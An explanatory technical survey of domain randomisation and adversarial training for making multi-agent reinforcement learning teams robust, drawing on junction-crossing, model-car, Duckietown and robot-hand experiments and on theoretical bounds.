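# Domain randomisation and adversarial training for robust multi-agent reinforcement learning

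## Teams trained in simulation and the disturbances they meet

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps its observations to its next action) to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents this way in a shared environment, and researchers have tried it on robot teams, traffic, power grids and simulated battles. Training usually happens in a simulator, and a team that works well there often fails elsewhere because real sensors are noisy, real motors respond differently, and other participants behave in ways the simulated ones never did. Two families of training methods address this problem: domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings and noise at random, and adversarial training, which pits the team against an opponent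 that earns reward when the team fails.

### A junction as a team problem

*SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the traffic simulator SUMO to train automated vehicles to cross a junction without traffic lights when they and human-driven vehicles reach it at about the same time. Ninety vehicles arrive on four roads. Half are automated, and the simulated human drivers of the rest are hesitant, ordinary or aggressive in equal numbers. Every tenth of a second, the automated vehicle at the head of each lane chooses Stop or Go if it is within 55 metres of the stop line. The vehicles exchange messages about position and speed, but messages can be delayed or lost, so two vehicles may have different information about the same traffic. After training, 97.53% of the vehicles cleared the junction and 0.10% were in a collision. When every automated vehicle always chose Go, 70.02% cleared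 it and 6.56% collided.

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by nine items, $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$ in slightly simplified notation:

- $I$ is the set of agents, here the automated vehicles.
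- $S$ is the set of states. One state is a complete description of the traffic: every vehicle's position, speed, lane and so on.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, here Stop and Go. One choice from each agent makes up a joint action.
- $T$ gives the probability that a joint action in one state leads to each possible next state. Braking distance, tyre grip and the human drivers' reactions all sit in $T$.
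- $R$ is the reward for a joint action in a state, a single number that the whole team shares.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives the probability of each observation.
- $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. Most work uses only one of these two.

Fan and colleagues fit the junction to this scheme by adding the average of the vehicles' own scores (for progress, delay, yielding and collisions) to a score for the traffic as a whole.

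No agent receives the state itself, so each policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ chooses actions using a history $h_i$ of the agent's own observations and actions. A single observation of a car twenty metres away does not show whether it is braking, and Amato notes that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. But using histories greatly increases the number of possible policies. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, Amato counts $2^{32}$ policies for one vehicle, over four billion, and for three vehicles the total is the cube of that number. That is too many to search exhaustively, so practical methods approximate with neural networks.

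### Training together, acting apart

Most of those methods follow centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any helpful information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that training typically assumes a simulator, where the central information is available. The agents therefore learn both the physics and how to coordinate from the simulator, with no central controller to step in later when one of them misbehaves.

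MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policies directly. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) train a policy network, which turns an agent's own observation into action probabilities, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward the team can still expect. The critic can take the global state as input because it is used only in training. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction, then makes the better-than-expected actions more probable and the others less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion in one update (20% at the junction). Agents of the same type usually share one policy network. Fan and colleagues instead give the critic each vehicle's own, possibly outdated,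 picture of the traffic, and centralise training only by pooling every vehicle's experience.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which instead gives each agent a network that outputs a value $Q_a$ for each of its actions. During training, a mixing network combines the chosen actions' values into one estimate, $Q_{tot}$, of the team's future reward. The mixing weights depend on the global state but cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's ($\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_a \geq 0$). If each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team therefore picks the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$, and the mixing network is not needed after training. However, QMIX cannot represent the values of a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another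 does at the same instant. Suppose two vehicles on crossing routes earn 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both stop and −10 if both go. The first vehicle does better to go if the second stops and to stop if the second goes, so no single ranking of its two actions is right in both cases.

MAPPO has no such restriction, but agents acting independently can still choose conflicting actions. Fan and colleagues add a step after the policy has chosen each vehicle's action. The vehicles broadcast their intentions, and each one changes Go to Stop if a conflicting request has higher priority. Without the broadcast, the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 1.22%.

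### Where a disturbance can enter

Much of the evidence on these algorithms comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of simulated battles introduced by Rashid and colleagues. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. In the 2021 comparison, MAPPO reached a median win rate of at least 84% on each of SMAC's 23 maps. This is nominal performance, measured in the same undisturbed environment in which the team trained. Disturbances can affect a team through its observations, its actions, the physics or the other agents, and each kind can come from random noise or from an opponent acting deliberately.

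| Where it enters | Indifferent noise at the junction | A purposeful opponent at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A position message arrives late | Someone forges positions, choosing the error that misleads most |
| Actions | The brakes respond a moment late | Someone turns a vehicle's Stop into Go at the worst moment |
| Physics | Rain lowers the tyres' grip | An opponent picks the road surface on which the team does worst |
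| Other agents | A driver brakes for no visible reason | A hijacked vehicle sets out to cause a collision |

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar scheme that groups disturbances by whether they act on observations, actions or the environment. For observations, they compare random noise, errors computed to do the most immediate harm, and errors chosen by a learned attacker. For actions, they replace the policy $\pi$ with the mixture $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, so that at $\epsilon = 0.1$ a different policy $\hat{\pi}$ picks about one action in ten. Here $\epsilon$ is a perturbation budget, a limit on how large or frequent a disturbance can be or how many agents it can affect, and a claim of robustness is hard to interpret without it.

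Their scheme counts a deviating teammate as an action disturbance. Giving other agents their own row is still useful, because a vehicle with one corrupted action in ten is mostly cooperating, whereas a hostile one may follow its own plan throughout. Other agents can also change, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists their actions and adaptations as a key source of mismatch between training and use.

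The rows overlap mathematically. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a team under a fixed attack on observations and actions obtains the same value as it would in an unattacked Dec-POMDP with suitably altered observations, dynamics and rewards. Training against a fixed attacker is therefore equivalent to training in another environment. An attacker that keeps learning is harder to treat this way, because the environment then changes while the team trains.

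The harm a disturbance does depends heavily on where it enters. Fan and colleagues delayed the vehicles' state messages by up to 180 milliseconds and, in separate runs, dropped up to half of them. Crossing times rose by one to two standard deviations, but collisions barely changed. They then had human drivers accelerate suddenly, brake hard or force their way across lanes, one driver every 12 to 22 seconds, in heavy traffic with mostly aggressive drivers. Collisions reached 8.42%, compared with 0.10% in heavy traffic alone and 0.36% with a majority of aggressive drivers alone, so the abrupt manoeuvres, alone or in combination with the other conditions, look like the main cause. When a message is late, a vehicle can wait because its information is old but still roughly correct, whereas a sudden manoeuvre can make that information wrong after the vehicle has committed to a move.

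StarCraft teams have been less tolerant of disturbances. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), QMIX and MAPPO won every undisturbed game on two maps. Neither was robust to disturbed actions or disturbed states, though MAPPO was somewhat less vulnerable to disturbed states.

### Why a team is more fragile than one agent

A lone agent has to recover only from its own mistakes, but in a team one agent's mistake also changes the environment of every teammate, because each agent learned to act around the others' habits. At a junction, for example, one vehicle may learn to go as soon as a second slows down, because in training the second always stopped after slowing. If a faulty sensor makes the second vehicle slow and then carry on, the first will be in the middle of the junction with the second coming at it, a situation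 absent from its training. Its next move will be just as unfamiliar to a third vehicle that learned to follow it through.

Lee and colleagues attribute brittle coordination to agents facing patterns of interaction that training rarely produced, once coordination partly fails. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) describes a small case from StarCraft in which one unit goes out of control and acts at random, and a healthy unit beside it also stops making reasonable choices. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already shown that an attacker could control the total team reward through a single agent.

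Li and colleagues separately measure how well a team performs after a disturbance ends, which they call resilience. They start the team in the state the disturbance left behind, switch the disturbance off, and add up the reward from there. Some policies that performed reliably under continuous disturbance failed from these starting states, often because few such states had appeared in their training.

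A change of partner can sharply lower a team's score, even with no noise and no opponent. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites baselines from Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. Teams trained by self-play, in which each agent practises only with copies of itself, average between 145 and 195 points across six kitchen layouts. When agents from separate runs of the same algorithm are paired, the averages fall to between −81 and 40, because the partners are competent but have learned different habits. The weakness comes from self-play training rather than from the game, since policies that the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote as program code averaged 137 to 211 with independently written partners.

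Self-play does not always produce policies that coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving policies from five independent runs, and they did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Perhaps lanes and road layouts leave less room for arbitrary conventions than a kitchen does. A team's fragility probably depends a good deal on how many equally good coordination strategies the task allows.

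### Three objectives

A designer who wants a team to withstand disturbances has to decide what to maximise. Let $e$ stand for one environment, including its physics and any disturbance, and let $J(\pi; e)$ be the expected discounted reward of the joint policy $\pi$ in it:

$$J(\pi; e) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, e}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Ordinary training maximises the nominal return, in the single training environment $e_0$:

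$$\max_\pi J(\pi; e_0)$$

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over a distribution $p$ of environments:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p}\left[J(\pi; e)\right]$$

A worst-case objective maximises the return in the most damaging environment within an uncertainty set $U$, the collection of disturbances or environments against which the policy is meant to hold up. Adversarial training approximates the inner minimum with an opponent:

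$$\max_\pi \min_{e \in U} J(\pi; e)$$

Papers use "robust" to describe performance either averaged over disturbances or in the worst case. Li and colleagues, for instance, define robustness as an average over disturbances but note that robust reinforcement learning mainly targets the worst case.

The ranking of two policies can depend on whether they are compared by average, worst-case or nominal performance. Suppose the junction's road surface has ten equally likely friction settings. Policy A scores 10 in nine of them and 0 in the slipperiest, while Policy B drives more cautiously and scores 7 in all ten. Policy A has the higher average, 9 against 7, but Policy B has the higher worst-case score, 7 against 0. If the nominal environment is one of the nine settings where Policy A scores 10, Policy A also ranks higher on nominal performance.

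Both comparisons depend on the designer's choices. If the slippery setting had probability $q$ instead of one tenth, A would average $10(1-q)$, and B would have the higher average once $q$ passed 0.3. The worst case depends on which settings are in $U$, regardless of their probabilities. If the slippery setting were removed, A would win by that measure as well, 10 against 7. Predicting the reward in an eleventh setting from either figure would require a further assumption, such as that reward changes gradually with friction. Without one, B might still score 7 there, or it might fail where A copes.

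A worst case is also harder to measure than to define. For physical settings such as mass and velocity, Li and colleagues draw 50 runs at random from the uncertainty set and report the worst result. If 1% of the set were disastrous, 50 independent draws would miss that 1% entirely about 60% of the time.

Teams trained in several simulated settings can still do much worse in new ones. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested MAPPO and QMIX in SMAX, a battle simulator in the style of SMAC. Both won nearly every game against the opponent they had trained on, but their win rates collapsed when it changed strategy. After training on several settings, including different enemy strategies, both won about 60% of games in those settings and roughly 20% in new ones. Adding a module that inferred the current setting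 from the agents' history narrowed the gap only slightly.

The direction of the change matters too. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) trained coordinators for firefighting missions in a forgiving scenario and a demanding one, then tested each in the other scenario. In the demanding scenario, the coordinator trained in the forgiving one scored −0.113, compared with −0.122 for random tactics and −0.088 for simple heuristics, but these differences were not statistically significant. The coordinator trained in the demanding scenario lost only a little performance in the forgiving one. With just two scenarios, this is only a hint that training on hard cases works better.

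## Randomising observations, actions and physics

Domain randomisation trains a team of agents in a simulator whose settings change from one episode to the next. Varying tyre grip, for example, makes the team find behaviour that works across many values, when it could otherwise come to depend on one. Researchers hope that the real world will resemble another sample of these settings, so that the policies can run on hardware without further training (zero-shot transfer).

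### The training loop

The designer lists the simulator settings that may differ from reality and gives each one a range. Let $\xi$ stand for one complete draw, for example a friction coefficient of 0.7, a message delay of 8 milliseconds and steering 5% weaker than intended, and let $p$ be the distribution that the draws come from. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw $\xi$ from $p$ and set the simulator accordingly.
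2. Run the team for an episode, adding random noise to its observations and actions if the designer wants it.
3. Do the same for many other draws, usually in parallel.
4. Update the policies to raise the average return over all these episodes.

The objective, which Zhao and Hospedales also use in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation* (2020), is the average return defined earlier, with $\xi$ now standing for the environment:

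$$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi;\xi)\right]$$

MAPPO and QMIX can both train on randomised episodes without modification.

The method comes from robotics. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, credit Tobin and colleagues with the visual version in 2017. Their object detector, trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2018, Peng and colleagues extended the idea to dynamics by randomising mass, friction, damping and latency, and their robot pushed real objects without fine-tuning. The same year, Tan and colleagues found that random physics alone did not get a four-legged robot walking on hardware. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors and then randomise only what remained uncertain.

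### Noise for a moment, physics for an episode

*Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines persistent disturbances with ones that change at every control step. Each parallel simulator multiplied the robot's joint stiffness and damping by factors between 0.3 and 3, which were drawn once and then kept fixed. It also added new Gaussian noise to the observations and actions at every step.

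The difference matters because independent noise averages out. If a position sensor errs by about 1 cm at each reading, the mean of 100 readings of a stationary object is off by only about 1 mm. If the sensor always reads 1 cm too far to the left, the mean is still 1 cm off after any number of readings. A policy trained only on step-by-step noise could therefore learn to smooth its readings without learning to handle a constant error. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) used both kinds of noise. Gaussian noise of either kind rarely produces the most harmful error, which is one reason to train against an adversary instead.

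Physical parameters can be drawn once for the whole team or separately for each agent. A shared draw suits rain, which lowers grip for every vehicle, while separate draws suit motor wear, which differs between vehicles. Suppose three vehicles can each have a strong or a weak motor. A shared draw gives two combinations, all strong or all weak, while separate draws give eight, six of them mixed. A policy trained only in uniform teams might learn to predict its neighbours' braking from its own, and these predictions would fail in a mixed team.

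*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites differences between individual drones as a reason to randomise even with accurate models of the aircraft. Its ranges are narrow: 10% either way for thrust, drag and inertia, 5% for mass, and a delay of up to 40 milliseconds. The policies flew physical drones without further training.

### Inferring the physics from experience

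When the physics stays the same for a whole episode, an agent can learn about it while acting. For example, if a car brakes hard but slows less than usual, a policy with memory of both the braking and the result can infer that the road is probably slippery.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe randomised training as a latent Markov decision process, in which the simulator picks an environment at the start of each episode and hides the choice from the agent. The best policy for a single known environment needs only the current state, but when the environment is hidden, the best policy generally depends on the history, which contains evidence about which environment was picked. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, can approximate such a policy. If an estimate of friction helps to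 earn reward, training favours networks that form one, even though they are not explicitly instructed to.

OpenAI's researchers looked for this in 10,000 simulated trials of their hand, each with 50 flips of the cube. The policy eventually needed about 4 seconds per flip, but the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer. When they wiped the network's memory partway through a trial without changing the physics, the next flip slowed down again. Flips also slowed when they redrew the physics and kept the memory, and the policy failed more often than after the memory wipe, probably because it was still acting on physics that no longer held. They averaged the times only over trials that reached all 50 flips, because otherwise the hard environments would have dropped out early and made the later flips look faster.

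This inference is harder in a team. If the gap to the car ahead closes too fast, the road may be slippery or the car ahead may have unusually strong brakes. Each agent also has different evidence.

### A junction and a racetrack with model cars

Hardware tests with several learning agents are uncommon. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of deploying and synchronising several machines. Samak, Samak and Krovi worked around this difficulty in *Mixed-Reality Digital Twins* (2024) and compared three levels of randomisation on two tasks.

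In the cooperative task, four model cars cross a junction without hitting one another or leaving their lanes. Each car observes its goal's location, receives the others' relative positions, relative headings and speeds by radio, and controls its own throttle and steering. A safe crossing gives a reward of 1, and a collision or lane violation gives a penalty of 0.425 times the remaining distance to the goal. MAPPO trains one policy on all the cars' experience. In the competitive task, two cars race each other with separate policies, each using its own speed and 27 laser distance readings. Training started from demonstrations consisting of five manually driven laps per car.

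The table gives the low level of randomisation. The noise figures are standard deviations, reading the published values as variances.

| Quantity | Junction | Racing | New draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position reading | 1 cm | – | Every step |
| Heading reading | 1° | – | Every step |
| Speed reading | 1 cm/s | 1 cm/s | Every step |
| Laser distance reading | – | 1 mm | Every step |
| Throttle and steering | 5% | 5% | Every step |
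| Surface friction | ±0.1 | – | Every episode |
| Communication delay | 0 to 10 ms | – | Every episode |
| Centre of mass | – | ±5 cm | Every episode |
| Suspension stiffness | – | ±100 N/m | Every episode |
| Tyre stiffness | – | ±2.5 N/rad | Every episode |

A single multiplier scales every entry in the table. Setting it to 0 turns randomisation off, 1 uses the listed values, and 2 doubles them. The four cars in one simulated copy of the junction share the same friction and delay. In the racing task, each parallel copy of a car has its own dynamics.

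For the hardware test, one physical car drove in an open space while its digital twin drove in the simulator among virtual peers. The policy read the virtual scene, the physical car carried out the command, and the car's own estimate of where it had ended up moved the twin. Samak and colleagues rotated the physical car through every role and made 16 simulated and 16 real runs for each policy. Their sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's simulated and real results:

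| Randomisation | Gap at the junction | Gap in racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.38% | 6.88% |
| Low | 4.12% | 2.88% |
| High | 33.85% | 8.98% |

A small gap between simulation and hardware doesn't by itself make a policy good, since one that always crashes in both has a gap of zero. The low level of randomisation also did best on the task. Success at the junction averaged a little over 45% without randomisation, reached 80% at the low level and was no higher than 40% at the high level. In racing, the low level was only slightly better than no randomisation.

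Sixteen runs is a small sample, so chance could account for part of the drop from 9.38% to 4.12%. The jump to 33.85% is harder to attribute to chance. It is also somewhat puzzling, because position errors of 2 cm and delays of up to 20 milliseconds do not sound extreme. The training may explain the jump more than the physics does. Each policy trained for a million steps, and its network had no memory from which to infer the current friction.

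Because the test used a single physical car, it also leaves out much of what makes a team fragile. The three virtual peers behaved exactly as the simulator predicted, so real-world error entered through only one vehicle at a time. Four physical cars could each react to the others' errors, which might widen the sim-to-real gap.

Samak and colleagues also laid a turf mat under the physical car and tested their best junction policy, the one trained at the low level of randomisation. Its success rate fell below 50%, then recovered to about 75% after further training on the mat in the same mixed-reality setup. The low level had varied friction by at most 0.1 either way, and the mat's effect on the car was evidently outside what the policy had been trained on.

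### Three robots in Duckietown

Candela, Parada and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real*, ran several physical vehicles together in Duckietown, a model town for small two-wheeled robots. Three robots drove around a loop with three parked ones in the way. Ten times a second, each moving robot chose to accelerate, brake, change lane or carry on. Its reward was its speed in metres per second, minus 5 for a collision, 5 for leaving the track and 0.5 for a lane change.

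Motion-capture cameras measured positions to within half a millimetre, so the robots had accurate data on one another's positions. But they responded poorly to commands, and small differences in their components made them all behave differently despite their shared design. Candela and colleagues therefore randomised the steering response, the motors and the steering error. The steering response and gain varied by up to ±20% at the medium level and ±50% at the high level. They trained one MAPPO policy at each level and one without randomisation, then ran each 30 times in simulation and 30 on the robots.

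The policy trained without randomisation earned the most reward in simulation but the least of the three learned policies on the real track, where the policy trained with a medium level of randomisation earned the most. On average, the policies trained with randomisation earned 1.85 times the reward of a conventional rule-based driver. They also changed lanes far more often on the real track than in simulation, apparently to avoid robots that were out of position.

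The policy trained with the most randomisation was the slowest, which lowered its reward, but it also had the fewest collisions and track exits. Whether this was "too much" randomisation therefore depends on how heavily the reward penalises accidents. If the collision penalty had been 50 instead of 5, this policy might have scored highest.

### Why wide ranges hurt

Averaging over conditions produces this kind of caution when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a car cannot tell how slippery the road is and must choose one braking point. Braking too early wastes a second, but braking too late causes a crash. Each slippery road added to the range makes the best braking point earlier, so the car also brakes early on dry roads. An agent with memory can avoid some of this caution by working out which road it is on. The cars in the junction experiment could not do this because their feed-forward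 network kept no record of earlier steps.

Wide ranges also make learning harder. Each policy update averages over episodes from different environments, and the estimated direction of improvement becomes erratic when the policy needs different changes in those environments. Zhao and Hospedales measured the effect on simulated walking robots, setting the width of the ranges with a parameter from 0 to 1, where 1 means a robot's mass varies by up to 50% either way. As the ranges widened, the return in training fell steadily. The return in a separate test environment rose at first, because variety helped, then dropped quickly beyond a width of about 0.5.

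The proposed remedy is to train two copies of the policy side by side, each in one environment at a time, with a penalty when they act differently in the same state. Each copy gets a steadier learning signal and still learns from the other. Test performance held up over much wider ranges with the same total number of simulated steps.

Some settings in a wide range may simply be impossible. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, deliberately started from ranges that included nonsense, such as a one-legged robot whose torso size ran from −0.1 to 0.2. Their method learns the distribution $p_\phi$ together with the policy, by maximising

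$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi;\xi)\,\log p_\phi(\xi)\right] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, p_\phi\right)$$

The first term moves probability towards settings where the policy earns a high return. The second measures how far $p_\phi$ is from the original wide distribution $p$ and keeps it from collapsing onto a few easy cases. The range of torso sizes shrank to between 0.0015 and 0.09, close to the range in which a policy can succeed at all. A weakness of the method is that it can also move probability away from settings that are hard but possible, such as slippery roads that the policy handles badly but may later have to drive on.

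### Widening the ranges automatically

OpenAI's method, automatic domain randomisation, lets the policy's success decide how wide the ranges should be. Each of the $d$ parameters has a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, and the simulator draws uniformly between them:

$$p_\phi(\xi) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} U\left(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H\right)$$

Each parameter's two limits start at the same value, measured on the real robot, so training begins in a single environment. Occasionally the algorithm sets one parameter to one of its limits, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that limit, it compares their average with two thresholds. If the average is above the higher threshold, the algorithm moves the limit outwards, and if it is below the lower one, the algorithm moves the limit back in.

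OpenAI's researchers compared automatic randomisation ranges with hand-chosen ones on a simpler task, in which the robot hand turns a block to one target after another, up to 50 times. With hand-chosen ranges, the policy averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges and the same training time, it averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. By the researchers' measure, the automatic ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-chosen ones. A longer and larger run, with automatic ranges at least twice as wide as the hand-chosen ones, averaged 32.0 successes on the real hand.

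Each of these averages comes from ten trials, and the comparison slightly understates how well manual ranges can work. An earlier policy with carefully tuned manual ranges had averaged 18.8, but the same policy averaged 4.0 when the researchers reran it after changes to the hand and the simulator. Manual tuning can work, but researchers have to redo it whenever the hardware changes.

Widening the ranges gradually matters, as well as how wide they become. Policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges took longer to learn when those ranges were wider, and all of them learned more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew. *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (2026) still uses gradual widening, expanding the variation in the robot's pose and in the friction between the cube's layers step by step to its full range.

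Widening the randomisation ranges kept helping on the robot hand, but soon did harm at the junction and in Duckietown. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. OpenAI's policy had a memory, which the junction policy lacked, and its ranges widened as it improved. For the Rubik's Cube, it also had the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, and the simulated cube had not been carefully calibrated, leaving more error for the ranges to cover. The model cars' simulator was fitted to data from the real vehicles, and their policy had a fixed range and far less training. A designer of a robot team who wants wide ranges should probably start by giving the policies memory and widening the ranges gradually.

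### Measuring before randomising

A designer can measure an unknown value instead of randomising over a range that covers it. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum, with a second simulator standing in for the real machine. The mass and length in the second simulator were 2.0 and 1.5, and the designer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

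Training on the initial guess of the mass and length gave a return of −771 on the stand-in. Using ten measurement runs to estimate these values raised the return to −344. Randomising around the initial guess barely helped, and even drawing from the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave only −749. With any measurements available, widening the range around the estimate lowered the return, and varying both values by up to 50% lowered it by 165 to 198 points.

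This is close to the best case for measurement, as Rizvi and Tomar point out, because only two values were unknown and both simulators used the same equations. Real motors have backlash and real tyres deform, and a simple simulator cannot reproduce these effects whatever mass and length it is given. When the initial guess was further from the truth and there were no measurements, randomising over some range did help.

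Measurement can also set the range itself. He and Xu describe methods that adjust the distribution until simulated runs match real ones, or until the policy scores better on the robot. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version that needs only recorded data. From recorded transitions (a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$), it chooses the distribution that makes the recording most probable:

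$$\max_\phi \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s' \mid s, a)\right]$$

As the amount of data grows, the distribution of simulator settings provably converges to the true parameters, and its width shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that some setting matches reality exactly and that the data can distinguish it from every other distribution of settings.

If all the robots in a fleet run the same policy, the randomisation width should not shrink to zero. Even if every Duckietown robot were measured perfectly, the robots would still differ from one another, and the shared policy has to work for all of them.

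### What theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove how far a policy trained with domain randomisation can fall short in the real environment. They too speak of a sim-to-real gap, but they compare the policy with the best possible policy for the real environment, where Samak and colleagues compared it with its own simulated results. To keep the two apart, call this one the shortfall:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathrm{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{real}}$$

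Here $V$ is the expected total reward over $H$ steps, with at most 1 per step. Their main result assumes that the simulator can produce $M$ environments, all equally likely in training, and that the real one is among them. The agent sees the full state and has a memory, and training finds the policy with the best possible average. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The shortfall is then at most of the order of

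$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

Because the shortfall grows more slowly than $H$, the shortfall per step approaches zero as episodes get longer. If the environments are easy enough to tell apart, the total shortfall grows only with powers of $\log H$.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose some policy $\hat\pi$ has a shortfall of at most $C$ in every one of the $M$ environments. The randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average shortfall cannot exceed that of $\hat\pi$:

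$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{Gap}_m(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; C$$

No shortfall is negative, so the shortfall in any one environment is at most $MC$. The rest of the proof constructs a suitable $\hat\pi$. When the environments are easy to tell apart, $\hat\pi$ first experiments to identify its environment and then acts optimally there, which requires memory. The factor $M$ also matters in practice, because a policy can be the best on average while almost all of its shortfall is in a single environment, and an adversary that chooses the physics would pick that one.

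For continuous ranges, the bound replaces $M$ with the condition that similar settings near the real environment give similar returns. The main term is divided by the probability that a random draw lands near the real environment. Wider ranges lower this probability and so loosen the bound. If five independent parameters matter and the designer doubles the range of each, the probability falls by a factor of 32, and the main term grows at least 32-fold if nothing else changes. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

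The theorem does not cover a team whose members act on separate observations. If the vehicles shared all their observations, one could treat them as a single agent with a joint action. Under decentralised execution, each vehicle acts on its own history, so one may adapt to a slippery road while another still brakes as if it were dry.

Continuous controls such as throttle and steering are a further difficulty. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that known bounds on the gap rely on a finite set of actions. Linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard test case in control theory, are an exception. The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) searches for one controller for many such systems, and at every iteration it keeps them stable and lowers the average cost.

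Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, ask how wide the distribution should be in such systems when the designer can run $N$ experiments first. Their bound on the excess cost contains the term

$$2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\mathbf{V}(p)\,\mathbf{H}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{V}(p)$ is the variance of the randomised parameters and $\mathbf{H}$ measures how much an error in each parameter matters. Width therefore costs most in the parameters to which the controller is most sensitive. If the designer centres the distribution on the estimate and shrinks it as the estimate improves, the excess cost falls in proportion to $1/N$, the best rate that any method can achieve. A controller designed for the worst case within the same region has a weaker guarantee once data are plentiful. With few experiments it often has the advantage, because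 it can keep the system stable on the basis of a rough estimate.

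## Training against a learned adversary

Random draws rarely produce the disturbance that would harm a team most. Adversarial training adds another learner, the adversary, to the simulator to search for it.

### A game with opposite rewards

Let $\pi$ be the team's joint policy and $\nu$ the adversary's policy. At each step the team and the adversary both act, and the next state depends on both. If the team receives $r_t$, the adversary receives $-r_t$, which makes the game zero-sum. With $J(\pi, \nu)$ as the team's expected return, training aims for

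$$\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi, \nu)$$

This is the worst-case objective from before, and the uncertainty set is now everything the adversary can do within its budget.

The usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that an equilibrium $(\pi^*, \nu^*)$ always exists with a single agent, a single adversary and finitely many states and actions. If the agent plays $\pi^*$, no adversary within the budget can push the return below $J(\pi^*, \nu^*)$.

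### The alternating loop

The standard training procedure comes from work on single simulated robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treat an error in the simulator as an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force acts on the robot's feet, opposite to its motion. A robot that can handle the most damaging forces should therefore handle many modelling errors, without the designer having to list them.

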